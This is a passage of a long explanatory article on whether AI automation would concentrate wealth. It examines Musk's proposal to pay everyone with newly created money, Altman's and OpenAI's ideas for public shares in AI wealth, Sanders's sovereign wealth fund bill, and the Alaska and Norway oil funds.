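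Trammell and Patel worry that ordinary savers increasingly miss out on such gains. Private companies, whose shares the public usually can't buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. For example, people who invested in SpaceX years ago made enormous gains, while those who bought shares at the June peak had lost almost half their money by late July.

### Would the gap keep growing?

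More broadly, Trammell and Patel argue that inequality would keep growing after machines had replaced workers. They borrow the argument from Thomas Piketty's *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, which held that inequality grows because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when extra capital raised wages, but will probably be right about an automated future. They don't say when that future will arrive.

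Suppose one family has $1 million, earns 10% a year and saves all of it. Another has $100,000, earns 7% a year and spends half the return. After 30 years the first family has $17.4 million and the second has $281,000, so the gap has grown from tenfold to 62-fold. Today the second family's children might close some of that gap with good jobs, but they couldn't if nobody could earn much from work.

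Trammell and Patel conclude that a progressive tax on capital, coordinated across countries, is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They also explain why such a tax would be so difficult to coordinate. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries and one of them raises its tax, so she puts all her new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, she will have twice as much in the low-tax country after about a decade; if it earns 100%, after a year. A country that attracted enough robots this way might outgrow all the others and ignore their complaints.

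The economist Brian Albrecht replied ten days later in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). He accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income, perhaps from 30% to 70%, but doubts the share will reach 100%. Either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people throughout the economy, or capital would have to grow forever without its return falling too low to attract savers. A shortage of land could stop that growth.

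Albrecht thinks rapid progress could stop it too, by making machines obsolete. If a $10,000 robot loses half its value in a year because a better one comes out, it has to earn more than $5,000 that year for its owner to profit. This may slow investment in robots, but it probably doesn't protect workers much, since the robot lost value because its successor can do more for the same money.

Albrecht also argues that taxing capital would hurt workers. As long as people work with machines, a tax that discourages investment leaves them with fewer machines and lower wages. This objection mostly stops applying once labour adds almost nothing to output, because wages then hardly depend on investment. Albrecht is largely describing the transition to that point, while Trammell and Patel are largely describing what comes after it. In 2036 the economy is more likely to be in the transition.

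### Could competition spread the gains?

Inventors have rarely kept much of what their inventions are worth. William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators captured about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Rivals copied the innovations, prices fell, and buyers got most of the rest.

Something similar may be happening in AI. Moonshot, a Chinese company known for models that anyone can download and run, released Kimi K3 the week before Musk's interview. Musk told The Economist that Kimi K3 was getting quite close to Anthropic's Fable, which he considered the smartest model available. If free models stay that close behind, AI companies can't charge much for the ones they sell. But free models still need chips and electricity, so some of the income may move to their owners.

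Competition can't remove the ordinary return on capital. Suppose a cleaning robot costs $2 an hour to build and run, and its owner needs another 20 cents to make the investment worthwhile. A monopolist might charge $15, but competition would push the price towards $2.20. The owner would still get the 20 cents, and if other robots built this one and mined its metal, much of the $2 would go to their owners. Trammell and Patel's argument therefore doesn't depend on monopolies. Nordhaus's figure also comes from a period when most people had wages to spend on the cheaper goods.

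Another reply is that equal consumption matters more than equal wealth. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, the analyst Ben Thompson asks why anyone would need to own the robots "if every material desire is already met". Consumption is likely to be more equal than wealth, because the owner in the ten-person economy can't eat 91 times as much as each of her neighbours. If she spent 23 of her 273 and invested the rest, she would consume about eight times as much as each of them.

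But her neighbours would still have only half of what they used to. Thompson reasons that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, but he doesn't explain why the robots' owners would serve people who can't pay. He doubts that today's property rights would survive such a change, and he may be right, but in that case a political change, not AI itself, would spread the wealth.

Thompson also expects new jobs to appear. He notes that 81% of Americans worked in farming in 1810 and about 1% did two centuries later, and that the new work paid much better. But the farmers who left the land found jobs that machines couldn't do. If machines can do every job, workers will have to rely on customers who prefer a human, and Thompson thinks many customers will.

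### Would ownership still matter if goods were free?

Wealth and power don't always go together. Altman runs OpenAI without owning shares in it, while millions of people own shares through pension funds and have no say in how companies behave. Musk kept control of SpaceX when his fortune halved. Beddoes told him that he had more than 80% of the votes and could be removed only by a vote of shares he controlled. Musk didn't dispute this, but replied that the founders of Google and Meta also control their companies, and that he needs control to pursue projects such as a Moon base, which would hurt profits in the short term.

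He also told her that taxes would eventually take about three-quarters of his fortune, and that it only gave him control over his companies' direction for a while. *The billionaire who did away with money* (Bellofiore and Vertova, 2026) compares him to a king who says the crown gives him almost nothing, just the ability to reign. The article, published on a Marxist journal's website, is partly satire, but its criticism doesn't depend on Marxism. He uses his fortune mainly to decide what gets built, as his remark to Isaacson about resource allocation also suggested.

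That kind of ownership could matter even more if goods were free, because the owner could still refuse to supply people. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is an example. Russian forces were using terminals smuggled into occupied parts of Ukraine, so SpaceX and the Ukrainian government limited the service to an approved list. Musk acknowledged that this also cut off innocent people. Cheaper internet access would not have helped them. If one company's robots supplied a town with free food and electricity, the company could cut off the town in the same way, and residents without jobs or savings would have no other way to get them.

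Bellofiore and Vertova argue that Musk confuses the ability to produce things with the right to have them. They point out that when Beddoes asked Musk whether he would sell his robots or use them to make goods himself, he answered that it would be vanity to think he could control a superintelligent AI. That left open who would own the robots in the meantime. Bellofiore and Vertova are vaguer about their own alternative, in which people decide together what the machines make. A government that owned all the robots would have at least as much power as Musk, and its citizens might not be able to control it.

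Workers have had some power because owners needed them. They could strike, and some scholars think this helped democracy spread. If robots do the work, a strike costs the owners nothing, and a government with robot soldiers has less reason to fear a revolt. Trammell and Patel take this danger seriously but think democracy could survive it. They expect redistribution to become easier in one respect, since society would no longer need to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. They compare power to physical fitness, which people once got from their jobs and now have to get from the gym. The comparison is a little too reassuring, because people can start exercising after they lose a physical job, but it may be too late to demand a share of the wealth after they lose their bargaining power.

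Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist and early investor in OpenAI, wrote on X that he agreed with Musk that money won't matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, reports that Khosla had warned in a 2024 essay that a small elite might thrive while everyone else faced instability. Khosla is about as optimistic as Musk about what the technology can do, but by making politics a condition he concedes much of what Altman said.

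Musk also told Beddoes that controlling companies won't matter once AI is intelligent enough to be in charge. But somebody has to train that AI first. Musk wants to make sure it has good values, and the people who control the company that builds it will have a large say in what those values are. If he is right that humans will probably have lost control by 2036, it matters a great deal who owns the AI companies until then.

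## Could governments pay everyone with newly created money?

In her interview for The Economist, Beddoes asked Musk how people would live after machines took their jobs. He said there would be "universal high income", payments to everyone that would support a high standard of living, whereas a universal basic income would cover only basic needs. She asked whether people like him would have to pay much more tax to fund it, and he answered that the Treasury should "just simply issue people checks".

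Beddoes objected that cheques with no revenue behind them would cause inflation. Musk replied that inflation is the ratio of money to goods and services. If output rose by a thousand percent, he said, the government could create a great deal of money by changing numbers in a database, and prices would still fall as long as output grew faster than the money supply. He predicted that the problem would be deflation, not inflation. He said he would probably pay many trillions of dollars in tax and was fine with that, but that taxation would become "somewhat irrelevant" once money did.

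Musk had been saying this for months. In April 2026 he posted that federal cheques were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses*. In June he wrote that it was "better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury" (The American Bazaar, 2026). Barrington (2026) points out in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* that Musk has never named an amount, a starting date or eligibility rules.

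Barrington also recalls a more modest plan from February 2025, when Musk was leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting campaign. Trump considered paying a fifth of DOGE's savings to the public, or up to $5,000 per tax-paying household if DOGE saved $2 trillion. The plan never became law, and it would only have distributed money the government had stopped spending elsewhere.

The Treasury couldn't carry out the new plan alone. Congress has to authorise federal spending, and the Treasury covers it with taxes and borrowing. Banks and the Federal Reserve create most dollars, the Fed largely by buying bonds. To pay people with new money, the Treasury would have to sell bonds that the Fed then bought and kept, or Congress would have to change the law. These obstacles are political, and a government facing mass unemployment might well overcome them.

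### When would prices fall?

Musk's argument rests on what economists call the equation of exchange:

Money × velocity = prices × output

Velocity is the number of times an average dollar changes hands in a given period. If a village has $100, people spend each dollar once a day on bread, and the bakery makes 100 loaves a day, then a loaf costs $1.

If velocity stays the same, the price level rises in proportion to the money supply and falls in proportion to output. If output rises elevenfold, which is Musk's thousand percent increase, and money rises fivefold, prices end up at 5/11 of their old level, a fall of about 55%. If the government instead creates the money first, so that money grows by 50% while output grows by an ordinary 3%, prices end up at 1.5/1.03 of their old level, a rise of about 46%.

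Musk's arithmetic is therefore right, except that the ratio of money to output determines the price level, not inflation, which is how fast that level rises. Responding to an earlier version of the argument, the Auckland economist Robert MacCulloch (2025) similarly explained that prices stay constant when money grows as fast as output, so Musk's rule of letting output grow faster would make prices fall.

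But the policy only works if abundance comes before the payments start, and people may need the money sooner. Economists typically expect output to grow by 4% a year even with rapid AI progress. If AI takes millions of jobs while output grows at that rate, many people will need support but there will be few extra goods for them to buy.

### What would a high income cost?

Musk has given no figure, so this estimate assumes $60,000 a year for each adult, roughly what a typical full-time American worker earns. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the cheques would cost $16.2 trillion a year. That is about half of American GDP, which is around $32 trillion, and about three times the $5.23 trillion that the federal government collected in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Treasury Department (2026).

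Output growth would make the same payment much easier to afford. The figures in this table are based on constant prices, a constant number of adults, and federal revenue staying at its present share of GDP.

| Output compared with today | Cost as a share of GDP | Cost compared with federal revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 51% | 3.1 times |
| 1.3 times (3% a year for ten years) | 38% | 2.3 times |
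| 2 times | 25% | 1.5 times |
| 11 times | 5% | 0.3 times |

In the last row, the government could pay for everything with less than a third of its revenue and wouldn't need to create any money. But most federal revenue now comes from taxes on wages. If income moved from workers to owners, the government would have to tax owners more for revenue to keep up with GDP.

The last row also assumes that $60,000 would still be a high income. In an economy eleven times as productive, output per adult would be about $1.3 million. Someone on $60,000 could live well if goods were cheap, but would be far poorer than average. If the cheques rose with average income to stay "high", they would cost half of GDP however much the economy grew.

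Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Semafor that a basic payment of $1,000 a month to every American would cost $3.7 trillion a year, about half the federal budget. Even without such payments, the government spent about $2 trillion more than it collected in the first 11 months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Hits $2 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

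### How much of that could new money cover?

The equation of exchange also gives a limit on how much money a government can create each year without raising prices. With constant velocity, it is:

New money, as a share of GDP = growth rate of output × (money supply ÷ GDP)

The usual measure of the American money supply, M2, counts cash, current accounts, savings accounts and similar holdings. It was about $22 trillion in late 2025, or roughly 70% of GDP. If output grows at 3% a year, the limit on new money is about 2% of GDP, or $2,400 per adult. If output grows at 27% a year, the rate that would multiply it elevenfold in a decade, the limit is about 19% of GDP, or $22,000 per adult in the first year. Both are high estimates, because they leave no room for the money that banks now create by lending.

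So new money couldn't pay for a $60,000 cheque at the start, even with the growth Musk hopes for. Creating $16.2 trillion would increase M2 by 74% in a year. Prices would still rise by about 37% if output grew by 27%, and by about 69% if it grew by 3%.

The limit would tighten again when growth slowed. If output rose elevenfold and then went back to growing at 3%, the government could again create new money worth only about 2% of GDP a year, or about $27,000 per adult at today's prices. That might be plenty if basic goods were nearly free, which supports Musk's view. But it would be only 2% of average output per adult, and paying much more would require taxes or some other source of income. Tax would become irrelevant only if people were content with that amount.

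### What the equation leaves out

Velocity varies. M2 grew by 26% in the year to February 2021, according to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Elon Musk, the accidental monetarist?*, yet American consumer prices rose by less than 2% in that time. Many households saved their pandemic cheques, so the average dollar changed hands less often. Inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022 as people spent more, though the war in Ukraine and shortages of goods also contributed. A government that paid everyone with new money might see no harm for a year and conclude too early that Musk was right.

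Expectations can also push prices up before any robots arrive. If enough people believed Musk's claim that saving for retirement is pointless and spent their savings now, money would change hands faster and prices would rise, because shops would have no more goods to sell than before.

Musk's equation also doesn't show that deflation is coming, since a central bank can create more money to prevent it. He told Kamath that "you simply won't be able to increase the money supply as fast" as output (Pringle, 2025, *Elon Musk says only AI and robotics can solve the ‘insanely high’*). But he told Beddoes that creating money only means changing a database, so the money supply can grow faster than any factory can add robots. To keep inflation at the Fed's 2% target while output rose elevenfold in ten years, the money supply would have to grow about thirteenfold.

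The best argument for the cheques is that if the Fed has to create that much money anyway, it could give it to the public instead of buying bonds, an idea Friedman illustrated in 1969 with a helicopter dropping banknotes. Musk made this argument in April, when he said that if AI and robots increase output, the government must issue dollars to people or face "massive disinflation" (reprinted by Dramé, 2026, in *What Would Henry George Say?*). But central banks don't always succeed in stopping deflation. Japanese prices drifted down for much of the period from 1999 to 2012, even though the Bank of Japan kept interest rates near zero and created a lot of money.

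### Would falling prices be a problem?

Falling prices might reduce demand because people put off buying things that will be cheaper next year, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy*. This worry is easy to overstate when cheaper production is the reason prices fall. Americans kept buying televisions even as prices fell sharply.

Debt is a more serious problem. A nurse who earns $60,000 and owes $240,000 on her house owes four years' pay. If her wage falls by 55% along with prices, she earns about $27,000 and owes nearly nine years' pay. The United States went through a mild version of this from 1873 to 1896, when prices fell for most of the period while output grew strongly. Indebted farmers were so angry that William Jennings Bryan centred his 1896 presidential campaign on increasing the money supply.

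Deflation would also make the national debt heavier in real terms, according to *Elon Musk warns the U.S. is '1,000% going to go bankrupt'* (Ma, 2026). That is true if we measure the debt in goods, but a government repays its debt out of income. In the example where money grows fivefold and output elevenfold, prices fall by 55%, but total income in dollars still grows fivefold. The federal debt was $38.5 trillion in early 2026, about 120% of GDP. If the government borrowed nothing more, that growth would reduce the debt to about 24% of GDP. Musk's prediction of deflation is therefore consistent with his claim that AI will solve the debt crisis. But the government has to be able to tax the new income, and the nurse is no better off unless some of it reaches her.

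### Where the cheques would end up

Musk's equation has only one price level, so it can't show which prices would rise. Dramé, who writes for the Henry George School of Social Science, accepts that robots could supply more of most goods as people spent their cheques, but says they couldn't supply more land. If tenants in a city that can't add homes each bid a third of a $5,000 monthly cheque on rent, landlords collect almost $1,700 from each cheque and nobody gets a better flat.

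Dramé doesn't reject the cheques for this reason. He points to the economist Henry George, who argued in *Progress and Poverty* (1879) that rising land values should pay for a dividend to citizens. A tax on land would take back much of what the cheques added to rents without reducing the amount of land, but the government would still have to collect a tax.

Peter Earle makes a broader objection in The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics*. He argues that issuing money doesn't create income and only redistributes claims on what the economy produces. He is right, but people without jobs would need that redistribution, and the harder question is who would give up claims to provide it.

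In the village with $100 and 100 loaves, suppose the bakery's owner has $80 and everyone else has $20 between them, enough for only 20 loaves. If the government creates $60 and gives it to the others, the village has $160 to spend on 100 loaves, so the price rises to $1.60 and each side can buy 50. The higher price works as a tax on the owner. Taxing the owner $30 and giving the money to the others would have divided the bread the same way, with the price still at $1.

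It has also left all $160 in the bakery's till. The others will need more new money tomorrow, and the price will rise again unless the owner saves what she has earned. A tax would bring the same dollars back each day.

If robots bake 320 loaves, the $160 buys them all at 50 cents each. Each side gets 160 loaves, the owner is better off than before, and Musk's plan works. Outside the village, though, rich people keep most of their wealth in shares and property, which often rise in value with prices, while many poorer people hold mostly cash. Inflation would therefore take less from the rich than a well-designed tax would.

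### What economists made of the plan

The philosopher and economist Karl Widerquist has campaigned for basic income for decades and wants the payment to be as high as an economy can sustain. But in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, he calls Musk's claim about inflation "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking". He says it could come true, but a government couldn't rely on it every year and would probably have to tax wealthier people to restrain their spending.

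Widerquist also gives a much lower cost than Bourne. He and Jack Rossbach estimate that a basic income just large enough to end official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP. They count the net cost: somebody who receives $12,000 and pays $12,000 more in tax costs the government nothing. This is the fairer way to judge a basic income funded by taxes, but it doesn't help Musk's case, because if nobody pays the money back in tax, the government has to fund the full amount.

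Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, wrote that universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it", according to Fox Business. That is too strong for the United States, which borrows in dollars and can create them. Paying too much too early would more likely cause inflation. Sanyal also expects AI to create new jobs, in which case fewer people would need the cheques.

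Other critics worry that people would stop working. Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026) argues that the payments would cause the joblessness they are meant to relieve. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, describes a scenario in which the United States introduced a basic income in 1900, when about 40% of workers were on farms. Many who left farming would never have taken factory jobs, and the country would have had fewer cars and washing machines.

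This objection is strong while the economy still needs workers, but it would be weak if robots could make the washing machines. The essay says that if AI destroys a large share of jobs, output would soar, a basic income would be easier to finance and "we could do it then". This is close to Musk's position, but they disagree about whether it will happen, and the essay favors waiting until output has risen.

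### Is the AI boom raising prices now?

Musk told Kamath in November 2025 that deflation might begin in about three years, which would be around late 2028. For now, prices are rising. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA, 2026) estimated in August that consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3% in the second quarter of 2026, or 3.6% without food and energy.

AI could be adding to this. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), automation at first makes inflation worse. When firms need fewer workers, wages have to fall relative to prices to keep everyone employed. Employers rarely cut pay, so prices rise instead. Investment in new machines also pushes up interest rates. Later, more income goes to owners, who spend less of it than workers do, so demand weakens. Interest rates may then fall to zero, leaving the central bank little room to help.

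In that model, cheques would probably add to inflation in the first phase and help in the second, when too few people have money to spend. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or lower taxes on labour, which reduce firms' costs and support workers' incomes. But these measures would do little for people if nobody needed to hire them.

Their paper is theoretical, and real-world evidence is easier to find for particular prices than for inflation as a whole. Data centres added about $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving power-plant capacity for 2025–26 on PJM, the largest American electricity grid, according to the grid's independent monitor. Memory chips also became much more expensive in late 2025 as AI companies bought them up. These increases show that the boom is using scarce resources before it makes other things abundant, but they don't show how much of the 5.3% comes from AI.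 The Fed's rate rise in September doesn't show this either, because the Fed was responding to inflation from every source.

### People who live on cheques still use money

Even if everything went as Musk hopes, people would receive dollars, look at prices and decide what to buy, so currency would still exist. Basics could easily be nearly free, with people spending their cheques on other things. But income would still affect how people live, since somebody with a fortune as well as a cheque could outbid somebody with only a cheque.

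In the years before abundance, output is least likely to have grown enough to keep the cheques from raising prices. Musk could answer that the cheques are meant for those years, but that would not remove the risk of inflation.

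## Would shares in AI wealth work better than cash payments?

Musk would send people cheques of newly created money, whereas Altman would rather give them shares in companies that use AI. Their income would then grow when profits do, and the government wouldn't have to create dollars to pay them. This is difficult because other people already own those shares.

### From basic income to ownership

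Altman first explored cash payments. In January 2016, when he ran the startup investor Y Combinator, he announced a study of basic income. He wrote that he was fairly confident some version of it would eventually cover the whole country as technology eliminated jobs.

Five years later, in *Moore's Law for Everything*, he proposed an American Equity Fund funded by two taxes. Large companies would hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value every year, and owners of private land would pay 2.5% of its value in cash. The fund would divide the dollars and shares equally among all adults. Altman estimated this could give each of 250 million adults $13,500 a year within a decade, or about $3.4 trillion a year in total. He assumed company values would double in that time, as they often have, so the figure didn't depend on AI speeding up growth.

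He chose companies and land because he expected them to hold most of the wealth once machines did more of the work. The land tax would also recover some of the money that people spend bidding against each other for homes. The share tax is small each year, but if nobody sold, the public would own about 22% of the taxed companies after ten years.

In May 2024, Altman wondered on the All-In podcast whether people might get "universal basic compute", a share of a future AI model's computing capacity that they could use, resell or donate. On the comedian Theo Von's podcast in July 2025, he suggested dividing part of the world's AI output equally among everyone on Earth, and called this universal basic wealth. The idea makes most sense in an economy like the one Restrepo describes, where nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power. A fixed amount of computing would lose value whenever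 chips improved, so people would need a fixed percentage of the total. Those who wanted groceries instead of computing would have to sell their share at the market price.

*The Gentle Singularity*, published a month before that podcast, contains no scheme. Altman wrote that whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would get richer so quickly that governments could consider policies they never could before. He also wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in the hands of any person, company or country.

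On 30 April 2026, Sam Altman told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of The Atlantic, "I no longer believe in universal basic income as much as I once did." JBizNews' *Sam Altman Put $14M Into Studying Universal Basic Income* quotes him as "much more interested" in collective ownership. Weeks, a Substack writer, quotes him as saying this "could be in compute or in equities or something else". He still thought a fixed payment could be useful, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cash Transfers to 3,000 Low-Income Participants Over Three Years*.

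This was a smaller reversal than it sounds, because Altman's 2021 plan already included shares. He had also suggested sharing computing capacity two months before the first results from his own cash trial came out, so those results can't fully explain why he changed his mind.

### What $1,000 a month did

OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Altman founded, ran the trial. It enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois and chose 1,000 of them at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, starting in late 2020. The other 2,000, the control group, received $50 a month. Recipients' households had an average income of $29,000, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, so the money raised it by about 40%. When the trial began, 58% of participants had a job and 57% were parents, according to Pathways to Work, a US government review of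 employment research.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, July 2024) reported that the payments reduced the proportion of recipients in the labour market by 2 percentage points and their working time by about 1.3 hours a week. Excluding the payments, recipients' annual income was about $1,500 lower than the control group's. A later revision put the difference at about $2,000. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure, and the researchers found no sign that they moved to better jobs.

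They also spent about $310 a month more than the control group, mainly on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to friends and relatives. A companion paper by Sarah Miller and colleagues, *Does Income Affect Health?* (2024), found more hospital visits but no improvement in physical health.

Stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell significantly in the first year, but the effects had faded by the second and third years, according to OpenResearch's report, which Futurism quotes. Inflation may partly explain this. Prices rose by about 18% during the trial while the payment stayed at $1,000, so by the end it bought about 15% less. People may also have got used to the money, or begun to worry about losing it.

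The trial is good evidence of what low-income Americans do with an extra $1,000 a month when they can also find work, and most of them keep working. It is much weaker evidence about an economy with few jobs, where $12,000 a year would have to replace a wage instead of supplementing one. A thousand recipients across two states are also too few to push up rents, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund the payments. *ORUS Initial Findings* (2024), from University of Chicago Urban Labs, notes that the first papers don't cover effects on children or long-term outcomes.

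When people work less today, the economy produces less. If Musk is right and robots do nearly everything by 2036, it will hardly matter whether a recipient works 1.3 hours less a week. The fading relief from stress is more worrying for anyone who hopes money alone will make people content without jobs.

### OpenAI's public wealth fund

In April 2026 OpenAI turned Altman's interest in ownership into a proposal for a public wealth fund, one of many ideas in its paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*. In the paper, the company warned that economic gains might "concentrate within a small number of firms like OpenAI", as quoted by The Decoder.

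The fund would give every citizen, including those with no investments, a stake in growth driven by AI. It could hold a diversified mix of long-term assets in AI companies and in other businesses that adopt AI, and pay the returns directly to citizens. Gardels reproduces the full passage on the fund in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*.

OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) asks policymakers and AI companies to work out together how to "seed" the fund. It does not say how much OpenAI would contribute, how large the fund would be, who would run it or how much it would pay out each year. The paper separately raises the possibility of higher taxes on capital gains, corporate profits or automated labour, but does not commit any of that revenue to the fund. Altman's 2021 essay was far more specific.

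OpenAI called the ideas "early and exploratory" and invited comments. By 9 June it had received more than 400 responses, closed the inbox and begun choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000.

By then politicians had taken up the idea. Trump said on 5 June that he was open to giving the public a stake in leading AI companies. Later that month Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. The act would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Fortune (2026). His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could begin by paying everyone in America just over $1,000 a year.

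Altman discussed a fund with Sanders but favored a much smaller stake. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5% of its shares and wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to do the same. The OpenAI stake was worth about $42.6 billion, and any deal would probably need an act of Congress, according to Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake*. Tom's Hardware reported that none of the other companies had indicated it would take part.

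OpenAI's value has since risen to $1.25 trillion, according to *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). A 5% stake would now be worth $62.5 billion, or about $230 for each American adult. If a fund paid out 3% of that a year, each adult would get about $7 annually. Stakes in all the leading companies would bring in more. Sanders's figures imply that the companies his bill covers are worth $14 trillion, so a 5% stake in them would pay about $100 a person each year on his assumptions.

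No deal had emerged by early December. Meanwhile, Trump urged companies to pay a "dividend" to people living near new data centres but gave no details, according to TVN24's *Trump chce, by firmy płaciły "dywidendę" za centra danych*.

### What would a larger fund pay?

Suppose a fund owned 10% of all American capital, including factories, offices and software, and paid its entire income to adults in equal amounts:

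Payment per adult = output × capital share × fund's stake ÷ number of adults

The capital share is the part of national income that goes to owners. With output of $30 trillion, a capital share of 40% and 270 million adults, each adult would get about $4,400 a year. The table compares that with current figures and with an economy where output has tripled and most income goes to owners. Current output is about $32 trillion. Nonfarm businesses pay 53% of what they produce to workers, leaving 47% for owners, and the second row applies that 47% to the whole economy.

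| Economy | Output | Capital share | Fund's income | Payment per adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | $30 trillion | 40% | $1.2 trillion | $4,400 |
| Current figures | $32 trillion | 47% | $1.5 trillion | $5,600 |
| Round figures, output tripled | $90 trillion | 90% | $8.1 trillion | $30,000 |
| Current figures, output tripled | $96 trillion | 90% | $8.6 trillion | $32,000 |

Output triples between the second and fourth rows, but the payment grows almost sixfold because owners also receive a larger share of output. The best argument for Altman's preference is that a stake in capital pays more when income moves from workers to owners, while a fixed cheque stays the same.

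In the last row, total wages have fallen from $17 trillion to $9.6 trillion, a loss of about $27,000 per adult. The fund's $32,000 more than makes up for that on average, but someone who lost an $80,000 job would still be much worse off, while someone who never had a job would gain the full $32,000.

A fund helps much less before output has grown. Paying every adult a high income of $60,000 would cost $16.2 trillion a year, more than all American capital earns today. In the last row, the fund could pay that much by owning about 19% of capital.

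The calculation omits the cost of replacing worn-out machines, which is about a sixth of national output. Subtracting that reduces today's $5,600 to about $3,600. The calculation also includes some capital income that never arrives as cash, such as the benefit homeowners get from living in their own houses. A fund that paid out everything wouldn't grow. The formula also omits taxes and what the previous owners lose.

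Acquiring the 10% would be the hardest part. American capital is worth about three years of output, so a tenth would cost almost $10 trillion, nearly twice what the federal government collects in a year. Borrowing that much to buy shares would add about 30% of GDP to the national debt. A yearly 2.5% tax paid in shares, like the one Altman proposed in 2021, could give the fund 10% of the taxed companies in just over four years if it kept the shares, but shareholders would fight the tax.

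Most AI companies also pay little or nothing in dividends, so a fund that held only their shares would have to sell some each year to pay people. That works well while share prices are rising, but in a slump the fund would have to sell more shares to make the same payments.

### What Alaska and Norway did with their oil

Governments have run funds like this for decades. The two best-known ones both invest oil money, but they use the returns very differently.

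| | Alaska Permanent Fund | Norway's Government Pension Fund Global |
|---|---|---|
| Size in 2025 | More than $80 billion | About $2 trillion |
| Size per resident | About $110,000 | About $350,000 |
| What residents receive | A yearly cheque, $1,000 in 2025 | Public services; no cheque |
| Yearly limit on spending | 5% of the fund's recent average value | 3% of its value, as a guideline |

Alaskans voted in 1976 to save at least a quarter of the state's oil and mineral royalties, and residents received the first cheques in 1982. The cheques are popular, but their size still depends on politics. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut them roughly in half because low oil prices had caused a budget deficit, and Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that he could. His successor, Mike Dunleavy, promised much larger cheques and then proposed deep cuts to the state university and other services. Alaskans now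 argue almost every year about how to divide the money between cheques and services. In 2022, an election year with high oil prices, each resident received $3,284, more than three times as much as in 2025.

Alaska's cheques also provide evidence that the OpenResearch trial couldn't, because everyone gets them and they don't end after three years. The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* and found no fall in overall employment, though part-time work increased. But the cheques are only one or two thousand dollars a year, far too little to replace the income from a job.

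Norway's fund pays for more than a fifth of government spending. All the main parties have broadly accepted the spending limit, partly because many Norwegians feared that spending the oil money too quickly would cause inflation and damage other industries. Politicians instead argue about what the fund owns. In November 2025, parliament suspended the fund's ethical rules for a review, amid concern that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in large American technology companies.

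Norway's approach might suit health care or education better than cash, since a hospital can treat everyone but a cheque may not cover a sick person's bills. Cash lets people choose, and it is harder for a government to waste money it has already handed over. Altman's proposals are closer to Alaska's approach.

Both governments controlled their oil before anybody pumped it, so they could keep part of the income from the beginning. Washington lacks that advantage because AI companies already have shareholders, including millions of people who own shares through pension funds. Sanders argues that the public has a claim anyway, because AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge. That is a reasonable case for some public share, but not a reason to set it at 50% instead of 5%.

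### Who would control the shares?

Under Sanders's bill, a commission would use the public's votes to block company decisions it considered harmful. The president would nominate its seven members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* objects in its headline to the commission's power. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, warned that government ownership could lead to mass surveillance, 鲍 reported in *美国版“AI全民红利”* for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn.

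Government ownership could also weaken regulation. *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (WinBuzzer, 2026) cites experts who said the US government would be both shareholder and regulator. If the government held $7 trillion of AI shares and a new safety rule reduced their price by 10%, the public would lose $700 billion on paper. A president who had promised everyone a dividend would have a strong reason not to introduce the rule.

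Norway has dealt with some of this by putting its central bank in charge of investing and limiting the fund to 10% of the votes in any company. In November 2025 the fund, which held about 1% of Tesla, voted against a pay package for Musk that could be worth $1 trillion. The package passed with more than three-quarters of the votes.

A fund that follows Norway's rules can share profits without running the companies, but it does little about concentrated power. Altman told TMZ that he worried about power as well as wealth. Giving the public 5% of OpenAI would leave its management in charge, while Sanders's plan would move much of that power to politicians and their appointees. Congress could also pass specific limits on AI companies without the government owning any shares.

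### Is OpenAI trying to buy goodwill?

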